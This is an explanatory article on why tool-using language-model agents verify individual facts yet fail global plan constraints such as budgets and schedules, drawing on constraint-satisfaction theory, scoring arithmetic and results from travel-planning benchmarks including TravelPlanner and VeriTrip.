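# Why tool-using language-model agents can verify individual facts yet fail global plan constraints

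## Facts, constraints and the ways of scoring a plan

A language-model agent is a large language model that uses tools. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, in a fixed format, such as a search for flights to Chicago on 12 May. Software outside the model runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then makes another tool call or answers. Almost anything a program can reach can serve as a tool. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026) lists APIs (interfaces through which one program queries another), databases and executable functions as examples.

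Trip planning has become a common test for tool-using agents. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) chose it for *TravelPlanner* because a trip takes many lookups and because decisions about places, lodging, transport and meals depend on one another. Such tests have repeatedly shown that an agent can report every flight, price and opening hour correctly and still return an itinerary that no traveller could carry out.

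### One trip, three plans

Suppose a user asks for a one-night trip costing at most $600, with a private room and a museum visit on the day of arrival. The agent finds two flights, one for $300 that lands at 14:30 and one for $340 that lands at 10:30. It also finds two hotels with private rooms. Hotel A costs $260 and is next to the museum. Hotel B costs $160 and is 90 minutes from both the airport and the museum. The museum charges $25 and closes at 17:00, and meals come to $60. The traveller needs half an hour to get out of the airport and wants to drop off the luggage at the hotel before any sightseeing.

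Plan 1 uses the $300 flight and hotel A. The total is 300 + 260 + 25 + 60 = $645, which is $45 over budget. Plan 2 switches to hotel B, which reduces the total to $545, but the traveller leaves the airport at 15:00, reaches the hotel at 16:30 and gets to the museum at 18:00, an hour after it closes. Plan 3 keeps hotel B but uses the $340 flight. It costs $585, and the traveller gets to the museum at 14:00, three hours before it closes.

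Every fact in all three plans is true, and each price and time matches the records of the airline, the hotels and the museum.

The remaining combination, the $340 flight with hotel A, costs $685, so no single swap fixes plan 1. The cheaper hotel alone makes the traveller late, and the earlier flight alone adds to the cost of a trip that is already too expensive. The agent has to change both, even though choosing a more expensive flight seems wrong when the trip needs to cost less.

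A constraint is a condition that the plan has to meet. It is local if one item in the plan determines whether it is met. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a three-star hotel with a washing machine. The paper also counts as local any conditions that the user never mentions and the agent discovers while planning, such as an attraction being closed that day. A global constraint depends on several choices together. For travel, the paper sorts global constraints into time (no overlaps, sensible visit lengths, opening hours), space (a feasible route from each place to the next) and budget. In the worked trip, the private room is a local constraint, while the $600 limit and the arrival before closing time are global. The museum's closing time is a fact that one lookup establishes, but whether the traveller arrives by then depends on the flight, the hotel and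 two transfers.

### Why local checks do not add up

Computer scientists call this a constraint satisfaction problem. Van Hoeve's survey *The alldifferent Constraint* defines such a problem as a set of variables, a set of possible values for each variable, and constraints on which combinations of values are allowed. A solution gives every variable a value so that all the constraints hold at once. In the worked trip, the flight is one variable with two values, and the hotel is another.

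Local checks can all pass even when the whole plan is impossible. Suppose three activities must go into two free slots, morning and afternoon, and no two can share a slot. Any two activities fit, one in the morning and the other in the afternoon, but all three do not.

Passing the pairwise test is called arc consistency. Two variables are arc consistent if every value open to either one leaves at least one permitted value for the other. The three activities are arc consistent but have no solution. *The Power of Arc Consistency for CSPs Defined by Partially-Ordered Forbidden Patterns* (2016) presents the same case as a colouring problem, with three mutually connected points and two colours. Stanford CS221's *arc consistency* lecture notes use three neighbouring provinces on a map, with the comment "Locally, everything looks fine."

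The pairwise test doesn't count the values available to the whole group. Hall's theorem, which van Hoeve restates, gives the exact condition for variables that must all take different values: a solution exists if and only if no group of them has more members than it has values to share. Each pair of activities meets this condition because it has two slots, but the group of three fails it because it also has only two. Van Hoeve points out that "all different" can be rewritten as a list of pairwise conditions without changing its meaning, but that a program which then compares only two variables at a time loses information. To recover that information, the program has to consider all n(n − 1)/2 pairwise conditions for n variables at once. If it leaves one out, the two variables linked by that condition could take the same value.

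Budgets work the same way. Any two items in plan 1 cost at most $560 together, which is within the $600 budget, but all four together exceed it.

The three activities have no solution, whereas most travellers' requests have one. But a choice that passes every local check can also make a solvable problem unsolvable. Van Hoeve's survey opens with six speakers, one conference room and six one-hour slots. Frédéric and Maarten can speak only in slots 3 and 4, Krzysztof in slots 2 to 4, Jan-Georg in 2 to 5, Sebastian in 3 to 6, and Luca at any time. Frédéric and Maarten fill slots 3 and 4, which forces Krzysztof into slot 2, Jan-Georg into 5, Sebastian into 6 and Luca into 1. An organiser who starts by booking Luca into slot 5 breaks no rule and leaves each of the other five speakers with an available slot, but the programme can no longer be completed.

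### Checking a finished plan and finding one

Testing a finished plan takes little computation, and the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of entries. A program adds up the prices, compares the total with the limit, and goes through the day once to check that each arrival comes before the next closing time.

Finding a plan can take far more computation than checking one. A constraint solver builds what van Hoeve calls a search tree. It picks a flight, then a hotel that may fit with it, and continues until every choice is made or no option fits. At a dead end it backtracks, returning to an earlier choice and trying another value. In the worked trip, a solver that starts with the $300 flight reaches a dead end because hotel A breaks the budget and hotel B breaks the schedule. It must then give up that flight, even though it is the cheaper one. This trip has only four combinations,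 but a plan with ten choices and twenty options for each has about ten trillion.

In general, problems of this kind are NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every case as the problems grow. Many cases are still simple, and plenty of real trips have enough slack in money and time that the first reasonable attempt works. The theory gives a reason to expect that revisiting earlier choices will matter, but it does not excuse an agent's failure on a given trip. Benchmark builders make sure that their queries can be solved. Xie and colleagues, for example, had people write a valid plan for each of their 1,225 queries.

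A plan that a program can check systematically with little computation can also be hard for a language model to check by reading it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning*, asked language models to judge whether finished travel plans met all their constraints. GPT-4o scored 45.5% and DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 48.9% on a balanced set of good and bad plans, where guessing would score about 50%. On workout plans, which have fewer overlapping constraints, the same models scored 84% and 82%. Both models are now old, so these scores are a poor guide to how well current models check plans.

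Language models used as judges can also be lenient. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) reports that, by rule-based checks, 57.4% of answers to writing tasks with five instructions followed all five. With GPT-4o as the judge on the same kind of task, the figure was 81.5%. TravelPlanner and DeepPlanning both score plans with a checker, a program outside the model that tests the finished plan against each condition.

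### Three levels of score

A fact-level score is the share of single checkable details in a plan that match the source:

fact-level score = details that match the source ÷ details checked

*VeriTrip* (2026), a travel benchmark built on web pages, reports a score of this type called factual reliability, the percentage of factual cells in the itinerary that are correct.

Scoring by small units of fact comes from research on written text. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split machine-written biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and computed the share that Wikipedia supported. They likened these to the "summarization content units" that Nenkova and Passonneau proposed in 2004 for comparing summaries. They objected that all-or-nothing grading gives zero both to a text with two thirds of its facts right and to one with a tenth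 right. That objection seems fair for biographies, since a wrong graduation year leaves the rest of the life story as useful as before. It seems weaker for plans, since a correct ticket price is of little use to a traveller who arrives after closing time.

The method gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong snack price in a plan counts as heavily as a wrong departure time. The open-source version, *OpenFActScore* (2025), keeps this assumption. As Min and colleagues acknowledge, the score also measures precision but not recall. It covers only the facts in the text, so an itinerary with no hotel could score 100%.

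The constraint-level score counts conditions one by one across all the plans. Xie and colleagues call it the micro pass rate:

micro pass rate = conditions satisfied, summed over all plans ÷ conditions that apply, summed over all plans

They also group the conditions by kind. Hard constraints are those the user states, such as a budget. Commonsense constraints are those nobody should have to state, such as not visiting the same attraction twice. The macro pass rate is strict within one kind:

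macro pass rate = plans that satisfy every condition of that kind ÷ plans tested

The plan-level score is strict about everything:

plan-level score = plans that satisfy every condition of every kind ÷ plans tested

TravelPlanner calls this the final pass rate and DeepPlanning calls it case accuracy. Let s(i, j) be 1 if plan i satisfies condition j, and 0 if it does not. The score for a plan with k conditions is the product s(i, 1) × s(i, 2) × … × s(i, k), which is 0 if the plan fails any condition. The final pass rate is the average of these scores over all the plans.

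The example trip shows how much these numbers can differ. The table adds one more local condition, that the museum is open on that weekday.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Score across the three plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details match the source | all | all | all | Fact-level: 100% |
| Hard: total at most $600 | no | yes | yes | |
| Hard: private room | yes | yes | yes | Macro, hard: 67% |
| Commonsense: museum open that weekday | yes | yes | yes | |
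| Commonsense: arrival before closing | yes | no | yes | Macro, commonsense: 67% |
| Conditions satisfied | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Micro, all conditions: 83% |
| Whole plan | fails | fails | passes | Plan-level: 33% |

Both macro rates are 67%, but the plan-level score is 33% because the budget and the schedule failed in different plans. A reader could not have calculated the plan-level score from the two macro rates alone.

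### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring

Part of the gap between the constraint-level and plan-level scores arises because probabilities multiply. If a plan has k conditions and the agent meets each one independently with probability p, the chance that it meets all of them is p^k.

TravelPlanner lists eight types of commonsense constraint and five types of hard constraint, though not every query imposes all thirteen. If an agent meets each of k = 13 constraints with probability p = 0.95, its plan passes with probability 0.95^13, or about 51%. The pass rate is about 25% at p = 0.90 and 88% at p = 0.99. For 90% of its plans to pass, the agent would have to meet each constraint about 99.2% of the time.

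Independence is an assumption, and real failures may well violate it. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives the limits that hold whatever the dependence. If the agent meets condition j with probability p_j, then

1 − [(1 − p_1) + … + (1 − p_k)] ≤ chance that all k hold ≤ the smallest p_j

The proof takes two lines. A plan that meets every condition also meets the hardest one, so it cannot pass more often than the hardest condition does. And the chance that at least one condition fails is never larger than the sum of the separate chances of failure. (If the left side comes out negative, the lower limit is zero.)

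For thirteen conditions at 95%, the limits are 35% and 95%. It helps to picture 100 plans, which makes 1,300 checks and 65 failures:

- If the failures cluster, so that five plans fail all thirteen conditions, 95 plans pass.
- If they fall independently, about 51 plans pass.
- If they scatter as widely as possible, one to a plan, they spoil 65 plans and 35 pass.

The constraint-level score is 95% in each case. Independent failures are therefore not the worst case, and the plan-level score can fall below p^k. In the worked trip example, the budget and the schedule each fail in one of the three plans, so the lowest possible plan-level score is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The actual score equals this limit because the two failures are in different plans, leaving only one that passes. If both failures had been in the same plan, two would have passed.

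Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, had models write short texts with between one and twelve formal requirements, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a forbidden letter, and a program checked each requirement. Llama 3.1 405B satisfied 46.4% of the individual requirements and Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied 42.1%. The order reversed for complete texts, with Gemini satisfying every requirement in 39.4% of them and Llama in 12.4%. Gemini's failures mostly occurred together in the same texts, while Llama's were spread across more texts.

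Part of Gemini's clustering may come from how its responses were scored. The program was meant to score only the text between answer markers, but Gemini used the markers properly in just 47% of its responses. In the others, the program could score stray reasoning along with the answer, which would make the response fail several requirements at once.

More generally, Vasileva traces joint failures to shared features of the output. If the number of sentences is wrong, for example, every requirement that depends on it also fails. Similarly, one misread arrival time in an itinerary can ruin the museum visit, the dinner and the last train, so these failures cluster. Conflicting constraints make failures occur separately, because fixing one can cause another. An agent that fixes an overspend by choosing a distant hotel replaces a budget failure with a schedule failure, and many plans produced this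 way will have one fault each.

Because published scores are averages, raising a constraint-level score to the power k and comparing the result with the plan-level score can mislead in two ways.

Two agents can have the same constraint-level score but different weaknesses. Suppose one agent meets each of thirteen conditions 95% of the time, while another meets twelve local conditions 99% of the time each and one global condition 47% of the time. Both average 95%. If the conditions are independent, the first agent's plans pass 51% of the time and the second's pass 42%. Under any pattern of dependence, the second agent's plans cannot pass more than 47% of the time. The first agent's errors are spread evenly across the conditions, while most of the second's are on the global one. This difference shows only in the pass rates for each separate condition.

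Averaging p over strong and weak agents, or over easy and hard trips, causes the opposite error, because p^k then underestimates the average plan-level score. Take one agent with p = 0.99 and another with p = 0.80, each facing thirteen conditions. Their average p is 0.895, and 0.895^13 is about 24%, but their plan-level scores are 88% and 5%, which average 47%. Vasileva's pooled results show a discrepancy in the same direction. With eight requirements, the fifteen models met 40.7% of the individual requirements and satisfied all eight in 5.7% of the texts, whereas 0.407^8 is less than 0.1%. Yet after separating the models and the numbers of requirements, Vasileva found that failures were close to independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of requirements. So when p is an average over very different agents or tasks, a plan-level score well above p^k is weak evidence that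 a given agent's failures cluster.

Finally, p can fall as requirements are added. Vasileva found that the average pass rate for a single requirement started at about 72% and fell to 92.2% of its previous level with each one added. Harada and colleagues kept the task fixed and added up to ten compatible instructions. Accuracy on individual instructions declined somewhat, while accuracy on complete prompts fell much faster. Interference between particular instructions may be part of the reason. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tested 231 pairs of instructions and set aside 15 that no text could satisfy. About 12% of the remaining pairs failed far more often than expected from the success rates of the two instructions on their own.

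These measurements come from writing tasks, and the rates of decline may differ for itineraries. But they mean that a p measured on one condition at a time is likely to overestimate how often an agent will satisfy all thirteen.

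## TravelPlanner: the facts are supplied and the plan still fails

In TravelPlanner, an agent must plan a complete itinerary of three, five or seven days in the United States. A three-day trip stays in one city. Longer trips visit two or three cities in one state, and the agent has to choose the cities. The agent works in a sandbox, a frozen set of data and tools that gives every agent the same facts. Xie and colleagues filled it with nearly four million records, almost all of them flights. The rest cover driving distances, restaurants, attractions and places to stay.

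Easy queries concern one traveller with a budget. Medium queries involve two to eight people and add one requirement, such as a type of cuisine. Hard queries draw three requirements from a pool that also includes a ban on flying or driving. Twenty graduate students wrote the reference plans, spending about 12 minutes on each, and the researchers then reset each budget using the cost of the student's plan. The original budgets came from rough rules and could have been generous enough to let many more plans pass. The benchmark has 45 queries for training, 180 for validation and 1,000 for the final test, and later papers report scores on either the validation set or the test set.

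### Searching for facts and receiving them

Xie and colleagues ran the benchmark in two settings. In the two-stage setting, the agent searches for facts and then writes the plan. It uses ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. In the sole-planning setting, the researchers took the destination cities from the students' plans and put the relevant flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions directly into the prompt. A plan in the two-stage setting can fail because of a missing search or a bad combination of choices, and the sole-planning setting rules out the missing search.

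The table lists the eight commonsense constraints and five hard constraints, with GPT-4-Turbo's pass rates on the hard queries of the test set. GPT-4-Turbo was the best model in the original tests.

| Constraint | What the plan must do | Agent searches | Facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Commonsense* | | | |
| Within sandbox | Use only items that exist in the data | 33.9% | 79.3% |
| Complete information | Leave out nothing essential, such as a hotel | 58.0% | 96.2% |
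| Within current city | Keep each day's activities in that day's city | 68.3% | 82.4% |
| Reasonable city route | Move between cities sensibly | 54.9% | 99.1% |
| Diverse restaurants | Never repeat a restaurant | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| Diverse attractions | Never repeat an attraction | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| Non-conflicting transport | Not mix flights with the traveller's own car | 83.1% | 87.5% |
| Minimum nights | Stay as long as each lodging demands | 51.1% | 30.1% |
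| *Hard* | | | |
| Budget | Keep the total within the limit | 4.4% | 25.1% |
| Room rule | Respect needs such as pets or young children | 11.3% | 43.6% |
| Cuisine | Include the requested cuisines | 11.4% | 46.7% |
| Room type | Book the requested type of room | 13.8% | 56.7% |
| Transport | Avoid a forbidden mode of travel | 18.6% | 77.5% |
| **Whole plan** | Satisfy everything that applies | 0.3% | 2.2% |

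Across all 1,000 test queries in the two-stage setting, GPT-4-Turbo satisfied 63.3% of the commonsense constraints and 10.5% of the hard constraints. It produced a plan that met every constraint for six queries (0.6%). The other four models produced no such plans.

Much of this was poor fact-finding. On seven-day trips, the agent recorded an average of 0.8 flight searches, whereas the reference plans needed four. It then left gaps or invented details. Some agents searched for flights in the wrong year, got no results and repeated the same search until the run ended. The checker also counts these errors twice. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) explains that a plan that is incomplete or contains an item from outside the sandbox automatically fails the hard constraints as a group. The very low hard scores in the two-stage setting are therefore weak evidence of how well the agent handles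 a budget.

In the sole-planning setting, which supplies the facts so that the agent doesn't have to search for them, GPT-4-Turbo satisfied 80.6% of the commonsense constraints and 44.3% of the hard constraints, and its plan-level score rose to 4.4%. About one in five of its plans for the hard queries still contained something that was not in the data. In one case, the agent copied a flight number wrongly, giving the same number for the outward and return journeys although both flights were in its prompt.

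Xie and colleagues single out the budget and the minimum stay as global constraints, and these have the two lowest pass rates when the facts are supplied. A single listing states the minimum stay, but whether the plan meets it depends on how many nights the route leaves in that city. If failures were independent, the other seven commonsense constraints would all hold in about 48% of plans on the hard queries. Adding the minimum stay would reduce this to 14%, and adding the budget would reduce it to under 4%, before any of the user's other requirements. The actual figure was 2.2%. Multiplying the pass rates therefore accounts for most of the gap between the constraint-level and plan-level scores, but it does not explain why these two pass rates are so low.

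The researchers also tested greedy search, a conventional program that tries to minimise cost. It met 52.4% of the hard constraints on the test set, more than GPT-4-Turbo did with the facts supplied, yet none of its plans passed. Changing how the model was prompted to reason made little difference. With GPT-3.5-Turbo and the facts supplied, the pass rate was between 0.4% and 0.7% across four prompting strategies. One of them was Reflexion, in which the model reviews its failed attempts before trying again. In a Reflexion run with GPT-4-Turbo, the agent wrote that it needed to keep costs down and then picked items without regard to price.

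A stronger reasoning model did better, though not by much. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, gave the validation queries and all the necessary facts to OpenAI's o1-preview, an early thinking model, which writes a long private chain of reasoning before it answers. Its plan-level score was 10.0%, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4-Turbo on the same queries.

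GPT-4-Turbo met slightly more of the individual constraints than o1-preview, with 80.4% against 79.6% of the commonsense constraints and 47.1% against 41.9% of the hard ones. But o1-preview got more than twice as many plans entirely right, because its failures were concentrated in fewer plans. It met every hard constraint in 37.8% of plans, against 22.2% for GPT-4-Turbo. In *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later found that the full o1 model got 15.6% of plans entirely right, also on the validation set with the facts supplied.

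### Handing the combination to a solver

Hao and colleagues then had the model describe the problem to a constraint solver instead of writing the plan. They used the SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver Z3, a conventional program that handles logical and arithmetic conditions together.

One of their examples is a request for a five-day trip for three people from Atlanta to two cities in Minnesota. The budget is $7,900, the lodging must allow parties, and the group does not want to drive. The process has four steps:

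1. The model turns the request into a list of instructions in plain English. A trip to two cities needs three journeys, for instance, so the model writes that the first takes place on the first day, the last on the fifth, and the other on a day in between. Three worked examples in the prompt, written by the researchers, show the model how to do this.
2. The model converts each instruction into Python code. The code fetches flights, hotels and other records from the database and adds each condition to the solver's list.
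3. The solver looks for values that satisfy the whole list. Given enough time, it finds a solution whenever one exists. If none exists, it identifies a set of conditions that cannot all hold. The researchers stopped it after 30 minutes, a limit that affected 1.3% of the queries.
4. The model writes up the solver's answer as an itinerary.

With Claude 3 Opus, 93.9% of the test queries ended in a valid plan. GPT-4 reached 90.2%, or 97.0% when it first summarised the request in a fixed format. The cleanest comparison is on the 180 validation queries, where GPT-4 with the solver scored 93.3% and o1-preview planning alone scored 10.0%.

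Most of the remaining failures were missing plans rather than faulty ones. The system with Claude 3 Opus delivered a plan for 95.4% of test-set queries, and about 98% of those plans passed. Mistral-Large, the weakest of the three models in this role, delivered plans for only 69.9%, but 97% of those passed.

The most obvious explanation is that models can understand the conditions and state them correctly but cannot reliably find choices that satisfy them all at once, though two other changes in the experiment could also have contributed. The worked examples spell out nearly all the rules that the checker applies, including commonsense rules that a model planning alone has to guess. The database records also go straight to the solver, so the model never has to read and copy them.

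Neither seems able to explain a rise of more than 80 percentage points. In *Revealing the Barriers*, Xie and colleagues added reminders of the constraints to the prompts of models that planned alone, and GPT-4o's plan-level score rose only from 7.8% to 8.3%. Greedy search is also a conventional program, and it passed no queries. Satisfying the constraints jointly is the best-supported explanation for most of the gain.

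A second experiment by Hao and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They wrote 39 requests that no plan could satisfy and asked the system to negotiate changes, such as a higher budget or a different airline, with simulated users. It reached a workable request in 78.6% of cases on average, compared with 25.2% without the solver. However, the version without the solver also had only one round to make suggestions.

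The solver guarantees only that a plan meets the constraints in the code, so the method depends on someone writing them correctly. Hao and colleagues found errors in the constraints when they applied the method to new tasks. One task was to pick ten different blocks of certain colours with the highest total score. In two of 25 cases, the model omitted the requirement that the blocks be different, so the solver chose the same high-scoring blocks repeatedly.

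The plan for the Minnesota trip sends the group from Atlanta to Minneapolis by taxi, a ride of 16 hours and 26 minutes, and then schedules a sculpture garden and dinner for the same day. The group could manage that only by leaving in the middle of the night. None of TravelPlanner's thirteen constraints concerns the time of day, so neither the solver nor the checker can reject the plan for its timing. The 93.9% score measures whether plans satisfy the benchmark's conditions, which are looser than a traveller's.

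### Whether choices depend on the constraints

The solver experiment shows that models planning alone fail to combine constraints, but not what happens inside them when they fail. In *Revealing the Barriers*, Xie and colleagues tested whether the constraints influence a model's choices at all. Their method hides part of the prompt and measures how much less likely the model becomes to write the same plan:

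attribution score = probability of the choice with the full prompt − probability of the choice with one part hidden

Suppose a model selects a hotel with probability 0.60 when the price is visible and 0.55 when it is hidden. The price has an attribution score of 0.05. A score near zero means that the hidden part had little effect on the choice, and a negative score means that it made the choice less likely. The researchers rescaled their results so that 100 marks a dominant influence.

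They applied this to TravelPlanner with the facts supplied and to Blocksworld, a classic puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks one move at a time. In Blocksworld they hid the written rules, such as the rule that a hand must be empty before it picks up a block. In TravelPlanner the model has to match the user's request to the properties of hotels and restaurants, so they hid properties of the items the model had chosen, such as their prices. If a model picks a hotel because it is cheap, hiding the price should make that choice less likely.

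The constraints scored below 25 out of 100 for every model tested. For Llama 3.1 70B on TravelPlanner, cuisine was the only property that contributed much. Xie and colleagues also hid the user's question, which contains the goal, and found that its influence declined in the later steps of a plan. Success rates fell as plans grew longer, and the researchers conclude that the models lose track of the goal.

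The researchers could calculate these scores only for models with downloadable weights, from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, because OpenAI's interface did not give the necessary access. They also warn that a score's absolute size does not determine performance.

One of their own tests shows why. When they deleted the rules from the Blocksworld prompt, Llama 3.1 70B's success rate fell from 38.8% to 9.8%, so the rules had helped that model a great deal despite its low score. The much smaller Qwen2-7B's success rate rose from 2.4% to 3.6%, so the rules seem to have been useless to it at best.

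The question's influence may also fade because the model can infer much of the request from the plan so far. The calculation hides the question but leaves the earlier part of the plan visible. By the third day of an itinerary, that part already contains the city, the dates and the style of travel, so even a good plan could show the same decline.

After training on the 45 reference plans, GPT-4o met every commonsense constraint in 68.9% of validation plans, up from 31.1%. The share meeting every hard constraint rose only from 31.1% to 39.4%, and the plan-level score rose from 7.8% to 25.0%. GPT-4o-mini improved even more on the commonsense constraints, from 22.2% to 61.7%, but fell from 20.0% to 17.2% on the hard constraints. A model can learn a rule such as never repeating a restaurant from examples because the rule is the same on every trip, but it has to work out how to meet a budget of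 $1,700 again for each request.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has mostly returned to the harder setting, in which agents find their own facts. In *ATLAS*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2025) divided the work among several agents. Bui and colleagues combined a similar division with reinforcement learning and compared their system with DeepTravel, an earlier system that plans the whole trip in sequence. The table lists their plan-level scores alongside the earlier ones.

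| Method | Model | Source of facts | Queries | Plan-level score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | GPT-4-Turbo | Agent searches | Test | 0.6% | Xie and colleagues |
| Direct planning | GPT-4-Turbo | Supplied | Test | 4.4% | Xie and colleagues |
| Direct planning | o1-preview | Supplied | Validation | 10.0% | Hao and colleagues |
| Solver | Claude 3 Opus | Model's code queries the database | Test | 93.9% | Hao and colleagues |
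| Solver with summary step | GPT-4 | Model's code queries the database | Test | 97.0% | Hao and colleagues |
| Plain agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agent searches | Test | 19.5% | Choi and colleagues |
| ATLAS | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agent searches | Test | 35.0% | Choi and colleagues |
| DeepTravel | Qwen3-8B, trained | Agent searches | Test | 44.0% | Bui and colleagues |
| HiMAP-Travel | Qwen3-8B, trained | Agents search | Test | 52.7% | Bui and colleagues |

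The solver results are the highest, but they rely on rules that people wrote out in advance. HiMAP-Travel has the highest score among the agents that search for themselves, at 52.7%. All of these systems use models from 2025 or earlier, and Qwen3-8B is a small one, so the table does not show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

In ATLAS, one agent searches, a second lists the constraints, a third writes a plan and a fourth checks it. The checker is a language model. If it reports a mistake, the planner tries again. If it reports that no plan can work with the available information, another agent suggests what to search for next, such as hotels in a different city.

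On the validation set, one check raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 20.6% to 29.4%. Three checks raised it to 31.1%, and further checks added little. Allowing new searches then raised it to 44.4%. So some of the apparent failure to combine facts comes from collecting too few of them, since checking can't find a cheap hotel that the agent never looked up.

Choi and colleagues also replaced the sandbox with live web search and told the agent after each attempt which constraints it had broken. ATLAS's score rose from 26.1% to 83.9% after three rounds of this feedback. A plain ReAct agent reached 58.9%, even though every fact was accurate in about 76% of its plans. The high final score depends on someone being able to recognise and report the errors.

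In *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separate local from global constraints. Transport, meals, attractions and lodging each get their own decision procedure, which handles only the constraints on that part of the trip. A coordinator then checks the combination against the global constraints. If the parts together exceed the budget, it records the failed combination and has the procedures generate alternatives. The researchers report a 6.67% improvement over the previous best methods on TravelPlanner.

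HiMAP-Travel divides the trip by day instead. A coordinator chooses the cities and suggests a budget for each day, and separate agents plan the days in parallel. A conventional program keeps a shared record of the money spent, the places booked and the mode of transport. Before an agent can add a restaurant, this program checks that the group can afford it and that no other day includes it. If an agent cannot complete its day, it reports the problem and the coordinator revises the outline.

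The same model plays all the roles. Bui and colleagues trained it on the 45 training queries with a form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts each query several times, and training makes attempts like those that score above the average for that query more likely.

DeepTravel had the same model, training method and tools as HiMAP-Travel, so the difference between DeepTravel's 44.0% and HiMAP-Travel's 52.7% comes from how each system organises the work. Much of the difference depends on the shared record. Without it, HiMAP-Travel's validation score fell from 52.8% to 43.2%, slightly below DeepTravel's 45.6%. Removing the coordinator reduced the score to 39.8%.

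Bui and colleagues argue that sequential agents suffer from "constraint drift": as search results pile up, the model pays less attention to the original budget. On five-day trips, the sequential agent was within budget 98% of the time on day 1, 76% on day 3 and 42% on day 5. HiMAP-Travel was within budget 91% of the time on day 5. But spending accumulates, so overspending tends to show up late in a trip whatever causes it. An agent that paid full attention to the budget throughout but booked too expensive a flight at the start could produce the same pattern. HiMAP-Travel's record blocks purchases that break the budget, so its better figures don't show whether fading attention caused the sequential agent's overspending.

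The paper's most striking comparison is on queries with five or more constraints, where a plain ReAct agent passes 2.1% and HiMAP-Travel passes 36.8%. These figures are only a rough indication, because Bui and colleagues do not say which model the plain agent used or which queries they tested. They also give 36.8% as the score on the 60 most complex validation queries, although only 40 validation queries have five or more constraints. The passes they list for the easy, medium and hard validation queries add up to 60% of all validation queries, but they report 52.8% overall.

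Their test results by difficulty are consistent with the overall score. HiMAP-Travel passed 72.4% of the easy queries, 56.3% of the medium ones and 29.3% of the hard ones, while DeepTravel passed 61.3%, 44.8% and 25.9%. Dividing up the work and keeping a shared record raised the pass rate by about 11 percentage points on the easy and medium queries, but by only 3.4 on the hard ones.

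## VeriTrip: the claim that checking facts crowds out the plan

TravelPlanner's agents query databases in which each flight has one price and one departure time. In May 2026, researchers at Alibaba's mapping service Amap and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published *VeriTrip*, a test in which agents must gather facts from web pages, some of which contradict one another. As the requests became more demanding, the agents got more facts right but satisfied fewer of the users' preferences. The researchers attribute this to fact-checking, which they say uses up capacity the agent needs for the rest of the plan, most of all in thinking models.

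The pattern in the scores is clear. The explanation has weaker support, and several of the paper's own results count against it.

### A frozen web and a hidden table of facts

The sandbox holds 8,210 documents and 4,146 images about 15 cities in China and the United States. The researchers removed advertising and personal information but deliberately kept outdated opinions, conflicting reviews and factual errors. An agent can search the text, open a document or look for images similar to one it already has. Three more tools return restaurant details, which are scarce on the web pages.

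A second collection, which the agents never see, contains the answers. It has 57,773 entries on transport and about 16,000 on hotels, restaurants, attractions and other places. A language model, Qwen3-Max, extracted most of the facts from the documents, and people then checked each entry against its source.

The 228 queries come in three tiers. The 78 simple ones involve one or two travellers, two to five days and one to four preferences. The 74 complex ones involve two to eight travellers, three to seven days and two to eight preferences, and the 76 medium ones lie in between. In each query, a photograph replaces the name of a place the user wants to visit. The researchers cropped the photographs to remove the most recognisable features, so the agent has to work out what they show.

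The agent must return its plan as JSON, a structured text format that a program can read. In the simple and complex tiers, between 49% and 77% of each model's answers were valid. The checker then calculates several scores:

- Factual reliability (FR) is the fact-level score. Times and numbers must match the hidden table exactly, while names need only be close. Restaurant details do not count.
- The micro pass rate is the constraint-level score. It covers 14 conditions, such as staying within budget, having a bed for everyone every night and not starting any activity before the travellers arrive.
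- The preference fulfilment rate (PFR) is the share of plans that satisfy the user's preferences. There are up to five kinds: transport between cities, room type, must-see attractions, food and local transport.

The paper is inconsistent about how far a plan can exceed the user's budget and still pass the budget check. Its sample code accepts totals up to 50% over the limit, while its list of constraints allows 10%. For a $2,000 budget, the maximum would be $3,000 under the code and $2,200 under the list. The sample code also leaves meals out of the total.

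The table shows how each model's scores changed from the simple tier to the complex one. The researchers classed the last three models as thinking models.

| Model | FR (%) | PFR (%) | Micro pass rate (%) | Tool calls per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.8 → 68.6 | 64.1 → 50.0 | 89.4 → 85.8 | 32 → 37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.8 → 65.9 | 58.1 → 44.6 | 82.2 → 79.3 | 6 → 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 42.0 → 49.1 | 52.6 → 34.1 | 87.7 → 80.4 | 8 → 12 |
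| GPT-4o | 48.2 → 51.4 | 45.2 → 32.5 | 88.0 → 80.1 | 8 → 11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.9 → 53.2 | 28.2 → 6.8 | 79.2 → 78.9 | 7 → 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.1 → 47.9 | 45.9 → 36.2 | 75.4 → 73.8 | 7 → 12 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 42.1 → 45.6 | 64.6 → 46.2 | 84.5 → 76.8 | 21 → 24 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 41.3 → 45.6 | 66.5 → 36.5 | 84.3 → 79.1 | 19 → 29 |
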